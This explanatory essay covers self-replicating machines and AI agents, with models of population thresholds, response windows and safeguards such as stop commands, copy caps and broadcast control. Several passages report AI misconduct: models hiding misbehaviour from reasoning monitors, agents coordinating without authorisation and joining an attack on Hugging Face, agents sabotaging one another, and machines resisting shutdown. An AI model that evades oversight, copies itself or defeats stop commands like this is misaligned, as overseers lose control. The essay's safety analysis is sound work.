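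In every run, the population quickly reached the limit of 800 programs and then stayed between about 700 and 800. Most useful changes either shortened a program or helped it collect more energy. But by the end, the runs differed in how long the programs were, how fast they copied themselves and how many types there were. On measures like these, each run differed significantly from a third to a half of the others. When Taylor and Hallam compared how much each measure changed from one stage of a run to the next, they found almost no differences between runs.

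The two results are compatible because small differences add up. Two people who each toss a coin a thousand times follow the same process, but one may finish dozens of heads ahead. But the evidence that the runs followed the same process is fairly weak, because each comparison used only ten points from each run, too few to detect small differences.

Taylor and Hallam advise running any such experiment at least nine times. If a rerun has at most a two-thirds chance of resembling the original, the chance that eight reruns all resemble it is at most (2/3)<sup>8</sup>, or about 4%. Nine runs are therefore enough to show that outcomes vary, but an outcome that occurs in 1% of runs has only a 9% chance of appearing among them.

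Evoloops are loop-shaped patterns in a cellular automaton. Each loop carries instructions for building another, and encounters between loops can change the offspring, so evoloops can vary even though nothing in them happens by chance. Salzberg (2003), in *Emergent Evolutionary Dynamics of Self-Reproducing Cellular Automata*, recounts that in earlier small experiments the population always moved towards the smallest possible loop, after which evolution practically stopped. Smaller loops copy faster, but Salzberg found species in which selection did not depend on speed alone, and these kept evolving for far longer. The earlier experiments gave the same result each time partly because they covered few starting patterns.

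The longest experiment of this kind began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* bacteria from nearly identical founders. Researchers have kept them going since. All twelve became better at growing in their flasks. A curve fitted to the first 20,000 generations closely predicted their average improvement over the next 30,000. But after about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in every flask from the start and that *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. None of the other eleven had done this after more than 60,000 generations.

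In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported restarting the unusual population from frozen samples taken at different times. Only bacteria from generation 20,000 or later gained the ability again, apparently because an earlier change with no obvious effect had made it possible. Average performance was predictable for tens of thousands of generations, but nobody could have predicted the new ability from the averages. The copying process also changed, as half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates.

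### Are evolving AI systems bred or feral?

A 2026 dispute in *PNAS* concerned whether AI systems would evolve under human control. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They consider ecosystem scenarios especially dangerous and warn that they may come soon.

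Breeding carries risks too. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers have bred animals for traits such as milk or wool, which do not make them harder to control, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive people and escape. A replicator could be dangerous without human-level intelligence. The rabies virus changes its host's behaviour without any intelligence, and *Robot Evolution* (2021) points out that large numbers of simple robots could do serious harm by cooperating, as ants and wasps do.

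The summary also warns that imperfect control favours whatever can escape it. Suppose one machine in a population of a billion ignores the stop command. If the command removes all the others, the survivor can rebuild the population in thirty doublings, and then every machine will ignore the command. This takes far less time than the 145 generations in the earlier example, because the command removes almost all the competition at once.

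The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that present AI is domesticated. He and Simon Friederich had already argued in *The Selfish Machine* that AI "going feral" could be a grave danger, but that selection by people need not produce selfish machines. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry considers the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents modify their own code and the successful versions produce further versions. Müller and colleagues had described it as close to an ecosystem, but people chose the tests that determine which agents succeed. Boudry also argues that selection by many different breeders is not blind. Dog breeders with different aims produced many kinds of dog, and he suggests that a similar variety of aims would make it less likely that AI systems all became selfish.

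Chess programs are Boudry's main example of intelligence without danger. Decades of selection have made them far better than any human player without making them harder to control. The example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent with access to a network can copy files and run programs.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) argues that breeders can judge a complicated AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare failures. This concern is reasonable, since even a trial of a million copies would probably miss the one-in-a-billion fault in the earlier stop-command example. *What Does AI Want?* (Boudry) replies that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But a fault in an AI model is present in every copy at once, rather than confined to one litter.

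The reply also cites tests in which AI systems copied themselves, including Palisade's, as evidence that the transition to an ecosystem may be near. It calls Palisade's result "unauthorized self-copying", but the experimenters had instructed the agents to copy a model. The tests show that AI systems can copy themselves, but not that a population of them is already competing without human direction.

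Researchers also disagree about deception. Boudry maintains that a language model gains nothing by deceiving, because its future copies do not depend on whether the deception succeeds. Earlier, he also argued that selection works against deception because developers retrain models that appear to deceive. That holds only for deception that developers notice. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and some models learned to hide it. Models under human selection can therefore still develop a trait that their developers are trying to remove.

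The dispute also depends on how many generations dangerous traits would take to evolve. Boudry thinks a drive for self-preservation would take thousands of generations of blind selection, unless someone programmed it in. Each copy took about 54 minutes in Palisade's demonstration, and at that rate a thousand generations would take about 37 days. At 28 hours per copy, the fastest time estimated for household devices, the same number would take more than three years. In a later essay, Boudry refers to millions of rounds of selection, and a million would take about a century at 54 minutes each. Nobody has measured how many generations AI agents would need, so either side could be right about how near the danger is.

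If AI did go feral, Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because the Slammer worm infected nearly all its potential hosts before anyone could respond, though it could not change itself to get around the defences that followed. A reader of Boudry's essay was optimistic for another reason, which is that feral dogs keep many of the traits that people bred into their ancestors. A population of machines might likewise inherit some of the seed's restraint, although traits that reduced copying would tend to disappear over time.

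*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes a more practical way to tell breeding from open competition, by checking whether a system can create new instances, pass on changes, generate variation, face selection and act on the outside world. The agents in the market experiment had inheritance, variation and selection, but the experimenters did all the copying and the agents could only submit answers. By this test the agents were clearly bred, and they still developed a trait nobody wanted.

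### When would selection favour helpful machines?

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler suggested that machines would depend on people and therefore treat them kindly. Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to show that dependence alone would not make machines kind. If helping people benefits all machines equally, those that never help get the same benefit without giving anything up, so selection favours them. Helpful machines can spread only if people reward them in particular.

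The model divides machines into lineages, each with its own inherited policy. A machine can either divert a fraction c of its resources from copying to helping people, or use them all for copying. In each generation, there is a small probability p that a shared failure stops every machine in a lineage. People can then restore some of them.

Suppose first that people restore only helpful machines and that no machine can recover alone. If a fraction f of the lineage helps, its size after a failure is proportional to f, and its growth in normal times is proportional to 1 − cf. Selection favours the lineage with the fastest long-run growth, which has the value of f that maximises

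p ln(f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − cf)

Selection favours a lineage that helps a fraction f = p/c of the time, where p is the chance of failure and c is the fraction by which helping reduces growth. If p is greater than c, it favours one that always helps. If the chance of failure is 2% and helping reduces growth by 10%, the favoured lineage helps 20% of the time. A lineage that never helped would grow faster in normal times, but the first failure would wipe it out.

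People would not always identify the helpful machines correctly. Let s be the chance that they restore a helpful machine and 1 − s the chance that they restore an unhelpful one. Let h be the machines' own capacity to recover, as a fraction of what people provide. The favoured share of helpful behaviour is then

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

with negative results counting as zero and results above 1 counting as 1. The table uses the same 2% chance of failure and 10% cost throughout.

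| Conditions | Share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|
| People always identify helpful machines | 20% |
| People are right 95% of the time | 15% |
| People are right 95% of the time, and machines have a tenth of people's capacity to restore them | 4% |
| People are right 85% of the time | 0% |
| People are always right, and machines have a quarter of people's capacity to restore them | 0% |
| People are right 95% of the time and also give a bonus worth 12% of output in normal times | 100% |

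Restoring machines after failures therefore gives only a modest incentive to help, and that incentive disappears long before the machines become fully independent. Regular rewards work much better, because helping is always the better choice when the bonus is larger than what a machine loses by helping.

Nobody has measured p, c or h for a real population, so the percentages are not forecasts. They also depend on how long a generation lasts. If generations were half as long, the chance of failure in each would roughly halve. If helping still used a tenth of each generation's resources, the favoured share would then fall from 20% to 10%.

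Even if helpful behaviour becomes common, the conditions that favour it may not last. In the model, selection abruptly stops favouring help once a lineage is better protected by investing in its own ability to recover than by helping people. A growing population of machines would also have to share a fixed amount of human support, leaving less for each one. If the machines can keep growing without people, this eventually eliminates helpful behaviour, even if their technology does not improve.

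People might also stop distinguishing between helpful and unhelpful machines. Checking takes effort, and those who leave it to others still get most of the benefits. In Lo and Zhao's model, if the benefits are entirely shared, people who check gradually disappear, and then helpful machines do too. Checking can spread only if those who check keep enough of the benefit for themselves and enough people check at the start.

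In the model, a moderate penalty makes real help the best policy, but a severe one can make it more worthwhile for machines to fake helpfulness or evade control, so stronger penalties would not necessarily solve this problem. Helpful behaviour that depends on penalties also fades after people remove them, unless people reward it in some other way.

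## Can a population grow when a small group of the same machines would die out?

In the growth equations so far, adding machines either had no effect on each machine's prospects or worsened them through crowding. But machines can also help one another, in which case a large group may grow even though a small group of the same machines would shrink.

Suppose each van-sized machine on the plain makes half a copy a day on average and gets stuck in mud once a day. In a group of N machines, the chance that another is close enough to pull it out is N/(N + 10). A machine that gets no help never works again, so the net growth rate per day is

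r = 0.5 − 10/(N + 10)

With five machines r is −0.17, and with twenty it is +0.17. The population shrinks below a critical size of ten machines and grows above it. Bad luck can also wipe out a small seed of machines that work independently, but their average population grows from the start. Here even the average shrinks when there are fewer than ten machines.

### The Allee effect

Ecologists call this pattern the Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who published an experiment on goldfish with E. S. Bowen in 1932. They put ten goldfish together in a litre of water containing poisonous particles of silver, and ten others alone in a litre each at the same concentration. After seven rounds, the grouped fish had survived for 507 minutes on average and the isolated fish for 182. (The table in Allee's later book, *The Social Life of Animals*, has these figures under the opposite headings, but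 the text is clear that the groups lived longer.)

Chemical analysis showed that this happened because the fish secreted slime that turned much of the silver into a less toxic form. Ten fish cleared almost all of the silver from the water. The protection largely disappeared when ten fish faced ten times as much silver, so being in a group helped only because the amount of silver did not increase with the number of fish.

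The goldfish did not breed in the beakers, so the experiment showed that company improved survival but did not show that it made a population grow. *Demographic and Component Allee Effects in Southern Lake Superior Gray Wolves* explains that a benefit to one part of life, such as survival, need not raise a population's growth rate, because something else may cancel it. Allee's book also describes a case in which growth did depend on how many individuals were present. Single bacteria placed on a jelly containing a poisonous dye failed to multiply, and growth became reliable only when thirty or more started together. Thirty bacteria neutralised at least 200 times as much dye as one could, or nearly seven times as much each.

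An Allee effect is strong if small populations shrink, and weak if they grow but more slowly than larger ones. Only a strong effect creates a critical size below which the population shrinks. This threshold can be large. In *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod*, it was about 45% of the largest spawning stock on record for one cod population. Biologists have also observed the effect in bacteria they programmed, according to *Optimal dispersal in ecological dynamics with Allee effect in metapopulations*, so designed replicators can have it too.

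A strong Allee effect can make a population easier to eliminate. *Estimating Allee Dynamics before They Can Be Observed* notes that the effect may help people eradicate pests, since they only have to push the numbers below the threshold. A single machine that ignored a stop command could rebuild its population in thirty doublings if it could multiply alone, but it would probably die out if it needed help from others.

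### A model of cooperating AI agents

*Ecology of AI Agents*, by Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka (October 2026), applies this idea to AI agents that gain access to computers and use them to run more agents. Their model counts both new copies and existing agents that join the group. Each round of attempts lasts a time τ, during which a fraction μ of the agents disappears. A successful attempt adds κ agents for each agent taking part.

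When agents work alone, as in the earlier example, a population of any size grows only if each agent's success rate is greater than μ/κ. If all N agents instead work on one shared attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N), then

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

The population now grows when p(N) is greater than μ/κ. Whether it grows can depend on N, because a larger group may be more likely to succeed.

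To estimate how p rises with N, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. If each step leads to B further options on average, searching one level deeper takes about B times as much work. They assume that each extra level solves a fixed share of the cases that are still failing. They also assume that agents divide the search without repeating one another's work, so twice as many agents do twice as much. The failure rate then falls as a power of the group's size:

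1 − p(N) = (1 − p<sub>ref</sub>)(N/N<sub>ref</sub>)<sup>−β</sup>

Here p<sub>ref</sub> is the success rate measured in a test with N<sub>ref</sub> agents. The exponent β is the collaboration gain, which is larger if deeper searches solve more cases or if the tree branches less. Setting p(N) equal to the break-even rate p<sub>crit</sub> = μ/κ gives the critical population size:

N<sub>crit</sub> = N<sub>ref</sub> × [(1 − p<sub>ref</sub>)/(1 − p<sub>crit</sub>)]<sup>1/β</sup>

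In their example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, the break-even rate is 20% and β is 0.035. The failure rate therefore has to fall from 90% to 80%. Each doubling of the group multiplies it by 2<sup>−0.035</sup>, or 0.976, so this takes 4.9 doublings:

N<sub>crit</sub> = 16 × (0.9/0.8)<sup>1/0.035</sup> ≈ 463

A group of 400 would shrink on average and a group of 500 would grow, although every agent in both is the same.

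### How precise is the threshold?

Crawley and Tanaka chose these numbers as an illustration and do not offer the model as a precise forecast. Small changes to them change the threshold a lot, because the formula raises a ratio to the power 1/β, about 29 here. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Critical population size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Collaboration gain 10% higher (0.0385) | 341 |
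| Collaboration gain 10% lower (0.0315) | 673 |
| Collaboration gain of 0.069 | 88 |
| Collaboration gain of 0.025 | 1,779 |
| Group of 16 succeeds 13% of the time | 176 |
| Group of 16 succeeds 7% of the time | 1,182 |
| Break-even rate of 25% | 2,927 |

The gains of 0.069 and 0.025 are the highest and lowest that Crawley and Tanaka fitted to published results on a set of computer security tasks. If a laboratory made 100 attempts with 16 agents and ten succeeded, the true success rate could easily be 7% or 13%. Even if it knew β exactly, the laboratory could not tell whether the threshold was nearer 200 or 1,200.

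Chance blurs the threshold further, because the equation describes an average. Suppose a success adds as many agents as there already are, and 20% of the original agents disappear each round. A success then multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.8. At the break-even rate, ten rounds typically bring two successes and eight failures, which leave

1.8<sup>2</sup> × 0.8<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.54

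of the original population. The average over many such populations stays level only because a few lucky ones become very large. For a typical population to grow, the success rate has to exceed 27.5%, which takes about 7,800 agents instead of 463. The difference is smaller if each round changes the population less. If a success adds only 10% and losses are 2%, the typical population grows once it has about 615 agents.

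A group that starts below the threshold can also grow past it by luck. In the version with large steps, 300 agents have a 19% chance of succeeding at their first attempt, which would raise their number to 540. Adding agents does not average out this luck, because they all share the same attempt.

Growth just above the threshold would also be slow. With a thousand agents, the success rate would be about 22%, so the population would grow by an average of only 2% per round. The success rate would not reach 50% until there were more than 300 million agents.

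### What follows for safety tests

A laboratory that tested 16 of the agents in the example would correctly find that they could not sustain themselves, but it would be wrong to conclude the same about 1,000 of them. Replication tests of single agents have the same problem, because they cannot show how much a group would gain by cooperating. Anderson argues more broadly in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group may lack the safe properties of its members and may have dangerous abilities that none of them has. He adds that developers' published safety assessments hardly ever test groups.

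Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing", which means enlarging a population gradually and keeping it below its estimated critical size. To estimate that size, developers would first test larger groups in a controlled environment and measure how often they succeed, how many agents each success could add and how quickly people shut agents down. They would repeat the work for every new generation of models, since more capable agents or better cooperation would lower the critical size.

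The effect of a small increase in group size would be hard to measure. In the example, going from 16 agents to 32 raises the success rate from 10% to 12.2%. The laboratory would need about 1,700 attempts with each group for that difference to be twice its standard error. Comparing 16 agents with 256 would take only about 140 attempts with each group, because the expected difference is much larger, but the larger group would be more than halfway to the threshold. A sensible programme would probably increase group size in fairly large steps inside a very secure environment, then use much smaller populations outside it.

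Pacing also requires developers to know which agents belong to the same population. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments coordinated without authorisation, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A hundred groups of 16 agents are safely below a threshold of 463 only while they stay separate. If the groups can find one another, they should be counted as one population of 1,600, which is above the threshold.

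### What if resources, losses or communication change with size?

The model assumes that a success adds agents in proportion to the existing population, however large it is. This would make sense if one discovery let every agent set up more copies at once and there were plenty of suitable computers. If a success instead opened up 100 computers regardless of population size, 463 agents would gain an average of 20 per round and, with losses of 20%, lose about 93.

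If a shortage of suitable computers halved the number of agents each success added, the break-even rate would double to 40% and the threshold would rise from 463 to about 1.7 million. The break-even rate would keep rising as the population used up suitable computers, so growth would eventually stop even in a population that had passed the original threshold.

The model also assumes that each agent faces the same risk of removal in a large group as in a small one. A large group would probably be easier to notice, and defenders who found one agent might be able to identify the rest. If this raised the break-even rate by one percentage point each time the population doubled, starting from 20% at 16 agents, the threshold would be about 30,000 agents. If it rose by two points per doubling, there would be no threshold, because the group's success rate would never reach the break-even rate. However,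 a large group might apply its greater ability to avoiding removal, which would lower the threshold.

Communication may also limit growth, and Crawley and Tanaka calculate its effect on the threshold. If agents duplicate some of one another's work, so that doubling their number raises useful work by only about 65%, the threshold rises to 1,714 agents. If a shared channel or evaluator has limited capacity, useful work levels off as the population grows. With a levelling-off scale of 1,500 agents, the threshold is about 550, but no population could grow if the collaboration gain were below 0.026.

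In the remaining version, crowding makes useful work fall once there are more than 1,500 agents. The population grows only when it has between 761 and 2,610 agents, and it shrinks back toward 2,610 if it exceeds that number. Agents could avoid this upper limit by splitting into separate groups or leaving some agents idle, because useful work would then level off instead of falling.

### Does ability grow with numbers?

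OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published data on groups doing security tasks come from tests of its model GPT-5.6 Sol with only one, four and 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka got the gains of 0.025 to 0.069 by fitting a separate curve to these data for each of five levels of reasoning effort. The gains were larger on difficult web searches, from 0.113 to 0.328. Each curve was fitted to only three points, and many other curves would fit them equally well but give very different predictions for a thousand agents. The tasks also did not involve setting up new agents.

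*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested larger groups on software development. The agents had six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch, without Internet access or a central coordinator. Across five programs, the rebuilt software passed an average of 19.3% of tests with one agent, 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. For one of the programs, a document converter, the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

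If we use the share of failed tests as a proxy for the failure rate, the collaboration gain on the document converter was about 0.06 up to 128 agents and 0.04 from 128 to 1,024. A forecast that assumed a constant gain would have been too optimistic about the largest group and would have underestimated any critical population size. This is only one program, but it shows why extrapolating from small groups is risky. The larger groups also developed new ways of working. At 1,024 agents, several had specialised in combining other agents' work, although all had started with the same instructions apart from an identity number.

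A thousand agents used far more computing power than one, so the experiment does not show that cooperation uses computing power efficiently. This matters less for a growing population, because each new agent would bring its own computing power.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure while holding total computing power roughly constant. Using a team improved performance by as much as 81%, on financial analysis, and reduced it by as much as 70%, on a planning task in the game Minecraft. Agents could divide the financial research among themselves, but the planning task needed a few steps in the right order, and teams used much of their limited computing budget on messages. Teams also tended to do worse than one agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the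 time. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better, but extra agents would still have little to do on a task that has to proceed one step at a time.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* reported a test closer to the abilities in the model. A group of 45 agents that could share findings looked for flaws in 15 software projects and found 266, while agents working separately found 21 using about a quarter as much text. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods found a similar number of flaws for the same amount of text, so cooperation did not clearly improve efficiency there, though the group chose its own targets and built its own tools. Anderson expects cooperation to help more in real attacks, where acting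 in parallel lets a group do more before defenders respond.

### When agents obstruct one another

Adding agents can also increase interference between them. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes an experiment in which coding agents got almost the same results whether or not they could talk to each other. They had trouble agreeing on where in the code each should make changes.

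Anthropic found a similar problem when groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. The share of proposed changes that made it into the shared program fell as the groups grew, most steeply with the older models. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both groups completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared work and still completed a high proportion of their changes, although the games were bad with every model.

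Identical agents also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of the work the same name. In another, agents competing for a limited system sent it 2.4 million job requests, and it accepted 117. Crowding like this could limit the size of a population of replicators, since each agent's attempt to get ahead made the system less useful to all of them.

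Anthropic asked three agents to each convert the same program into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began shutting down each other's work and locking each other out. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs per model ended by force or were never resolved. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. These agents had conflicting instructions, whereas copies of one replicator might share a goal, so conflict may limit replicators less than the older models' results suggest.

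Better cooperation would make groups of agents more useful and less destructive in ordinary work. It could also raise the collaboration gain, which would lower the number of agents a population needs to sustain itself. Measuring this threshold with agents that interfere with each other's work on the same files could therefore greatly overestimate how many of their successors would be needed.

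## How much time would people have to respond, and what could limit replication?

Keeping a population below its critical size no longer helps once it is growing outside anyone's control. People then have only the response window in which to remove it. If the population grows exponentially, the window lasts for

T × log<sub>2</sub>(N<sub>max</sub>/N<sub>det</sub>)

where T is the doubling time, N<sub>det</sub> is the smallest population that people can detect and N<sub>max</sub> is the largest they can remove.

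Suppose people notice a population when it reaches 1,000 machines and cannot remove it once it passes 1,000,000. These sizes are only illustrative, since nobody has measured either for a real population. Growing from the first size to the second takes about ten doublings for any kind of machine.

| Doubling time | Response window | Extra time from a detector ten times as sensitive | Window if the growth rate is halved |
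|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds (the published figure for Slammer) | 85 seconds | 28 seconds | Just under 3 minutes |
| One day | 10 days | 3.3 days | 20 days |
| One year | 10 years | 3.3 years | 20 years |

In 85 seconds, only defences already running can help. Many sites took up to an hour to start blocking Slammer, long enough for the worm to double more than 400 times if it had not run out of computers. Ten days is enough time for emergency measures, and ten years is enough to pass laws, although people may spend much of that time disagreeing about whether there is a problem.

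Better detection adds little time, because the response window depends on the logarithm of N<sub>det</sub>. Finding the population at 100 machines instead of 1,000 gains only 3.3 doubling times. Halving the growth rate doubles the whole window, and people would have to notice the first machine to gain as much from detection alone.

People also need time to confirm an alarm, agree on what to do and bring in equipment. If that takes a week, a population that doubles daily grows from 1,000 to 128,000. Finney's attack with dormant seeds would leave no time to respond if it began with a million seeds.

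### How many machines could people remove?

The end of the window depends on the people as well as the machines. Suppose they can remove R machines a day, however many there are. The population then changes at the rate

dN/dt = rN − R

If people remove R machines per day from a population of N machines that grows exponentially at rate r, the population shrinks when N is less than R/r and grows when N is greater. For a population that doubles daily, r is 0.693 per day, so a team that can remove 100,000 machines a day can shrink any population smaller than about 144,000.

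The outcome changes abruptly at that size. If the team starts a week after detecting 1,000 machines, it faces 128,000 and eliminates them in just over three days. If it starts one day later, it faces 256,000, and the population keeps growing despite the team's efforts. It passes a million three days after that.

Doubling the team's capacity doubles R/r, which adds one day to the time between detection and the point of no return. Halving the growth rate also doubles R/r, but it makes each doubling of the population take twice as long too, so the time rises from 7.2 days to 16.3.

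A fixed removal capacity therefore creates a critical population size, even if each machine can multiply alone. Machines that need one another's help to multiply have a similar threshold. Removal capacity is most useful while the population is small.

Some methods, such as a software update or a stop command, reach every machine at once. If such a method removes a fraction k of the population per day, the net growth rate is r − k, and the population shrinks whenever k is greater than r, whatever its size. A single command that stops 99.9% of the machines sets the population back by ten doublings.

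The remaining 0.1% may be machines that ignore the command, in which case sending it again will not work. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research compares this with bacteria and insects that evolve resistance to antibiotics and pesticides. Doctors limit resistance in diseases such as tuberculosis by giving several drugs at once, and the same approach might work on machines. Suppose each of two stop commands fails on one machine in a million, and resistance to one is independent of resistance to the other. Sending both at once to a billion machines would have a 99.9% chance of stopping them all.

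Sending the two commands one after the other could be much worse than sending them together. The first command leaves about 1,000 machines, which take twenty doublings to become a billion again. All of that billion resist the first command, and if the second is sent then, it leaves about 1,000 machines that resist both.

### Leaving out an essential part

Designers could build machines that cannot copy themselves without a part, fuel or chemical that does not exist in nature, a design Freitas and Merkle call the vitamin architecture. If people supply enough of it for 1,000 new machines a day, the population can grow by at most 1,000 a day, however large it is. A team that can remove more than 1,000 a day can reduce a population of any size.

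Relying on imported parts need not reduce output much. If a system makes a share C of its own parts by weight, each kilogram of imported parts yields 1/(1 − C) kilograms of product. Freitas and Merkle give the example of 90% closure (C = 0.9), where each imported kilogram yields 10 kilograms of product. At 99%, it yields 100. The main drawback is that somebody has to keep making and delivering the missing item, which is easy for a factory near a port and very hard for a probe near another star.

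The limit fails if the machines find another source of the item. A stockpile big enough for a million machines would allow a single seed about twenty doublings, though a fuel that decays within days would be harder to stockpile than a metal part. Thieves might sell the item, or another industry might start making it in bulk. The limit could also fail if the machines evolve to do without the item, much as one of Lenski's twelve bacterial populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate.

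Ewaschuk and Turney (2005), in *Self-Replication and Self-Assembly for Manufacturing*, simulated replicators that stop copying themselves when their parts run out. In the simulation, tiny machines of four types drift in a liquid, and some bond into a chain. The chain attracts free machines, which line up beside it to form a second chain, and then the two separate. A chain that goes a long time without encountering a free machine stops copying itself and folds into a polygon. The polygons then join into a mesh, the product the user wanted.

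A folded chain can no longer replicate, so delivering more parts does not restart it. Ewaschuk and Turney also changed the bonding rules from an earlier version to make copying errors much rarer. The weak point is the timer that triggers folding. A chain with a broken timer could still copy itself when new parts arrived, and no other replicating chains would be left to compete for them.

### Sending the instructions from outside

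Designers could instead use a broadcast architecture, in which the machines contain von Neumann's constructor but no description of themselves. People keep the description and transmit commands for the machines to carry out. Copying stops when the transmission stops. The operators can also order the machines to disable themselves permanently, so Freitas and Merkle consider an onboard expiry clock unnecessary in most designs of this kind. Because the machines do not inherit a description, they cannot pass on errors in it.

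The signal has to reach every place where the machines work, which could be difficult underground or inside a building. If the transmitter fails, all the machines stop at once. The method wouldn't work for interstellar probes because they would wait years for each reply.

Whoever controls the transmitter controls the machines. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) describes a version in which the broadcast instructions are encrypted. Encryption could stop an outsider from sending instructions, but it could not stop an authorised operator from misusing the key. The machines' memory would also have to be too small to store the whole broadcast, because otherwise they could replay it without the transmitter.

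### Capping the number of copies

A counter in each machine could cut off its power after a set number of copies or generations. Freitas and Merkle point out that limiting only one of these is not a complete safeguard. Suppose copying stops after the tenth generation, but each earlier machine can make a copy every day for as long as it lasts. The population reaches 53 million on day 30 and 93 billion on day 60, because the early generations never stop adding to the later ones. If each machine can make only two copies but there is no limit on generations, growth remains exponential, as in the earlier example of ageing machines. With both limits the population stops at

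1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2<sup>10</sup> = 2,047

The small total also makes it less likely that any machine's counter will break. If each copying has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking the counter, the chance of at least one broken counter is about two in a million among 2,047 machines, but 63% in a population that grows to a billion. However, people must supply a new seed for every 2,047 machines. A cap also won't stop someone who deliberately removes the counter, or an AI agent that can edit its own files.

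### Factories that stay in one place

Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004) that molecular manufacturing does not need machines that can draw power and materials from their surroundings. Specialised tools fixed in a factory could make more tools and larger factories, with people supplying the power and materials. Jacobstein, who used the paper in revising the Foresight guidelines, compares a machine taken out of such a factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. Drexler, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, uses the example of a blacksmith's tools, which can do nothing alone, although a blacksmith can use them to make a second set.

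People would have more time to respond if the machines stayed in one place. The square machines in the earlier example have room to copy only at the edge of the group, so with one round of copying a day, they would take 685 days to grow from 1,000 to 1,000,000. Machines that could move to empty ground and double daily would take ten days.

Fixed factories are unsuitable for the tasks that make roaming machines most attractive, such as mining an asteroid without people nearby. Their products could also still be dangerous. Jacobstein considers the products a greater risk than the factory, and gives cheap weapons in large quantities as an example. A sufficiently versatile factory could also build a roaming replicator if someone gave it the design. Freitas and Merkle note that a commercial system can be useful without being able to build everything, and that one with a narrower range of products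 would be easier to build and safer.

### Do several safeguards add up?

Freitas and Merkle argue that designers can combine safeguards until the chance of failure is as low as they like. This is true if the safeguards fail independently. Three safeguards that each fail once in a thousand replications would all fail at once in one replication out of a billion.

But a billion copyings would still cause one such failure on average, and the safeguards may share a weakness. If the same program controls the counter, the fuel valve and the radio, one error could disable all three, and the chance of that might be closer to one in a thousand. Withholding both a part and a description would be a better combination, since a fault that gave a machine one would be unlikely to give it the other.

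### Defensive machines

People could also release machines that hunt the invaders. Like the standing population of microscopic inspectors that Freitas proposed, they would not have to replicate. If they did, they could outgrow a fixed removal capacity, but only if they multiplied faster than the invaders. Let I be the number of invaders and D the number of defenders when the contest starts, with doubling times T<sub>I</sub> and T<sub>D</sub>. The defenders catch up after a time

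log<sub>2</sub>(I/D) / (1/T<sub>D</sub> − 1/T<sub>I</sub>)

Suppose a million invaders double every day, and there are a thousand defenders. If the defenders double every 18 hours, they catch up after 30 days, when there are about a quadrillion of each. If they double every 12 hours, they catch up after ten days, when there are about a billion of each. A million defenders already in place would match the invaders from the start, so having defences ready matters more than a modest advantage in speed. The two populations may also use up the plain's ore before either side wins.

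Jacobstein supports deploying such an "immune system" in advance but acknowledges that skilled attackers could turn it against what it protects, as in an autoimmune disease. He also thinks attackers and defenders might keep adapting to each other. Replicating defenders would need the same limits as any other replicator. A generation cap or dependence on a scarce fuel would make them safer, but would also slow or stop them when people needed them most.

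### Limits that biologists have tested

Biologists have already built and tested replicators with some of these limits. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one, so nearly all of an insect's offspring inherit it instead of half. In 2018 Kyrou and colleagues reported giving caged populations of malaria mosquitoes a drive that makes females sterile. Within 7 to 11 generations every mosquito carried it, and the populations collapsed. That drive, however, has no built-in limit and might spread very widely outdoors.

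A split drive is designed to fade from a population. One piece of DNA copies itself only in insects that also carry a second piece, which makes an enzyme that cuts DNA. The second piece is inherited normally, so it does not spread by itself. If people supply it only once and carrying it reduces an insect's offspring by 10%, it becomes about two-thirds rarer over ten generations. The first piece stops spreading as the second disappears.

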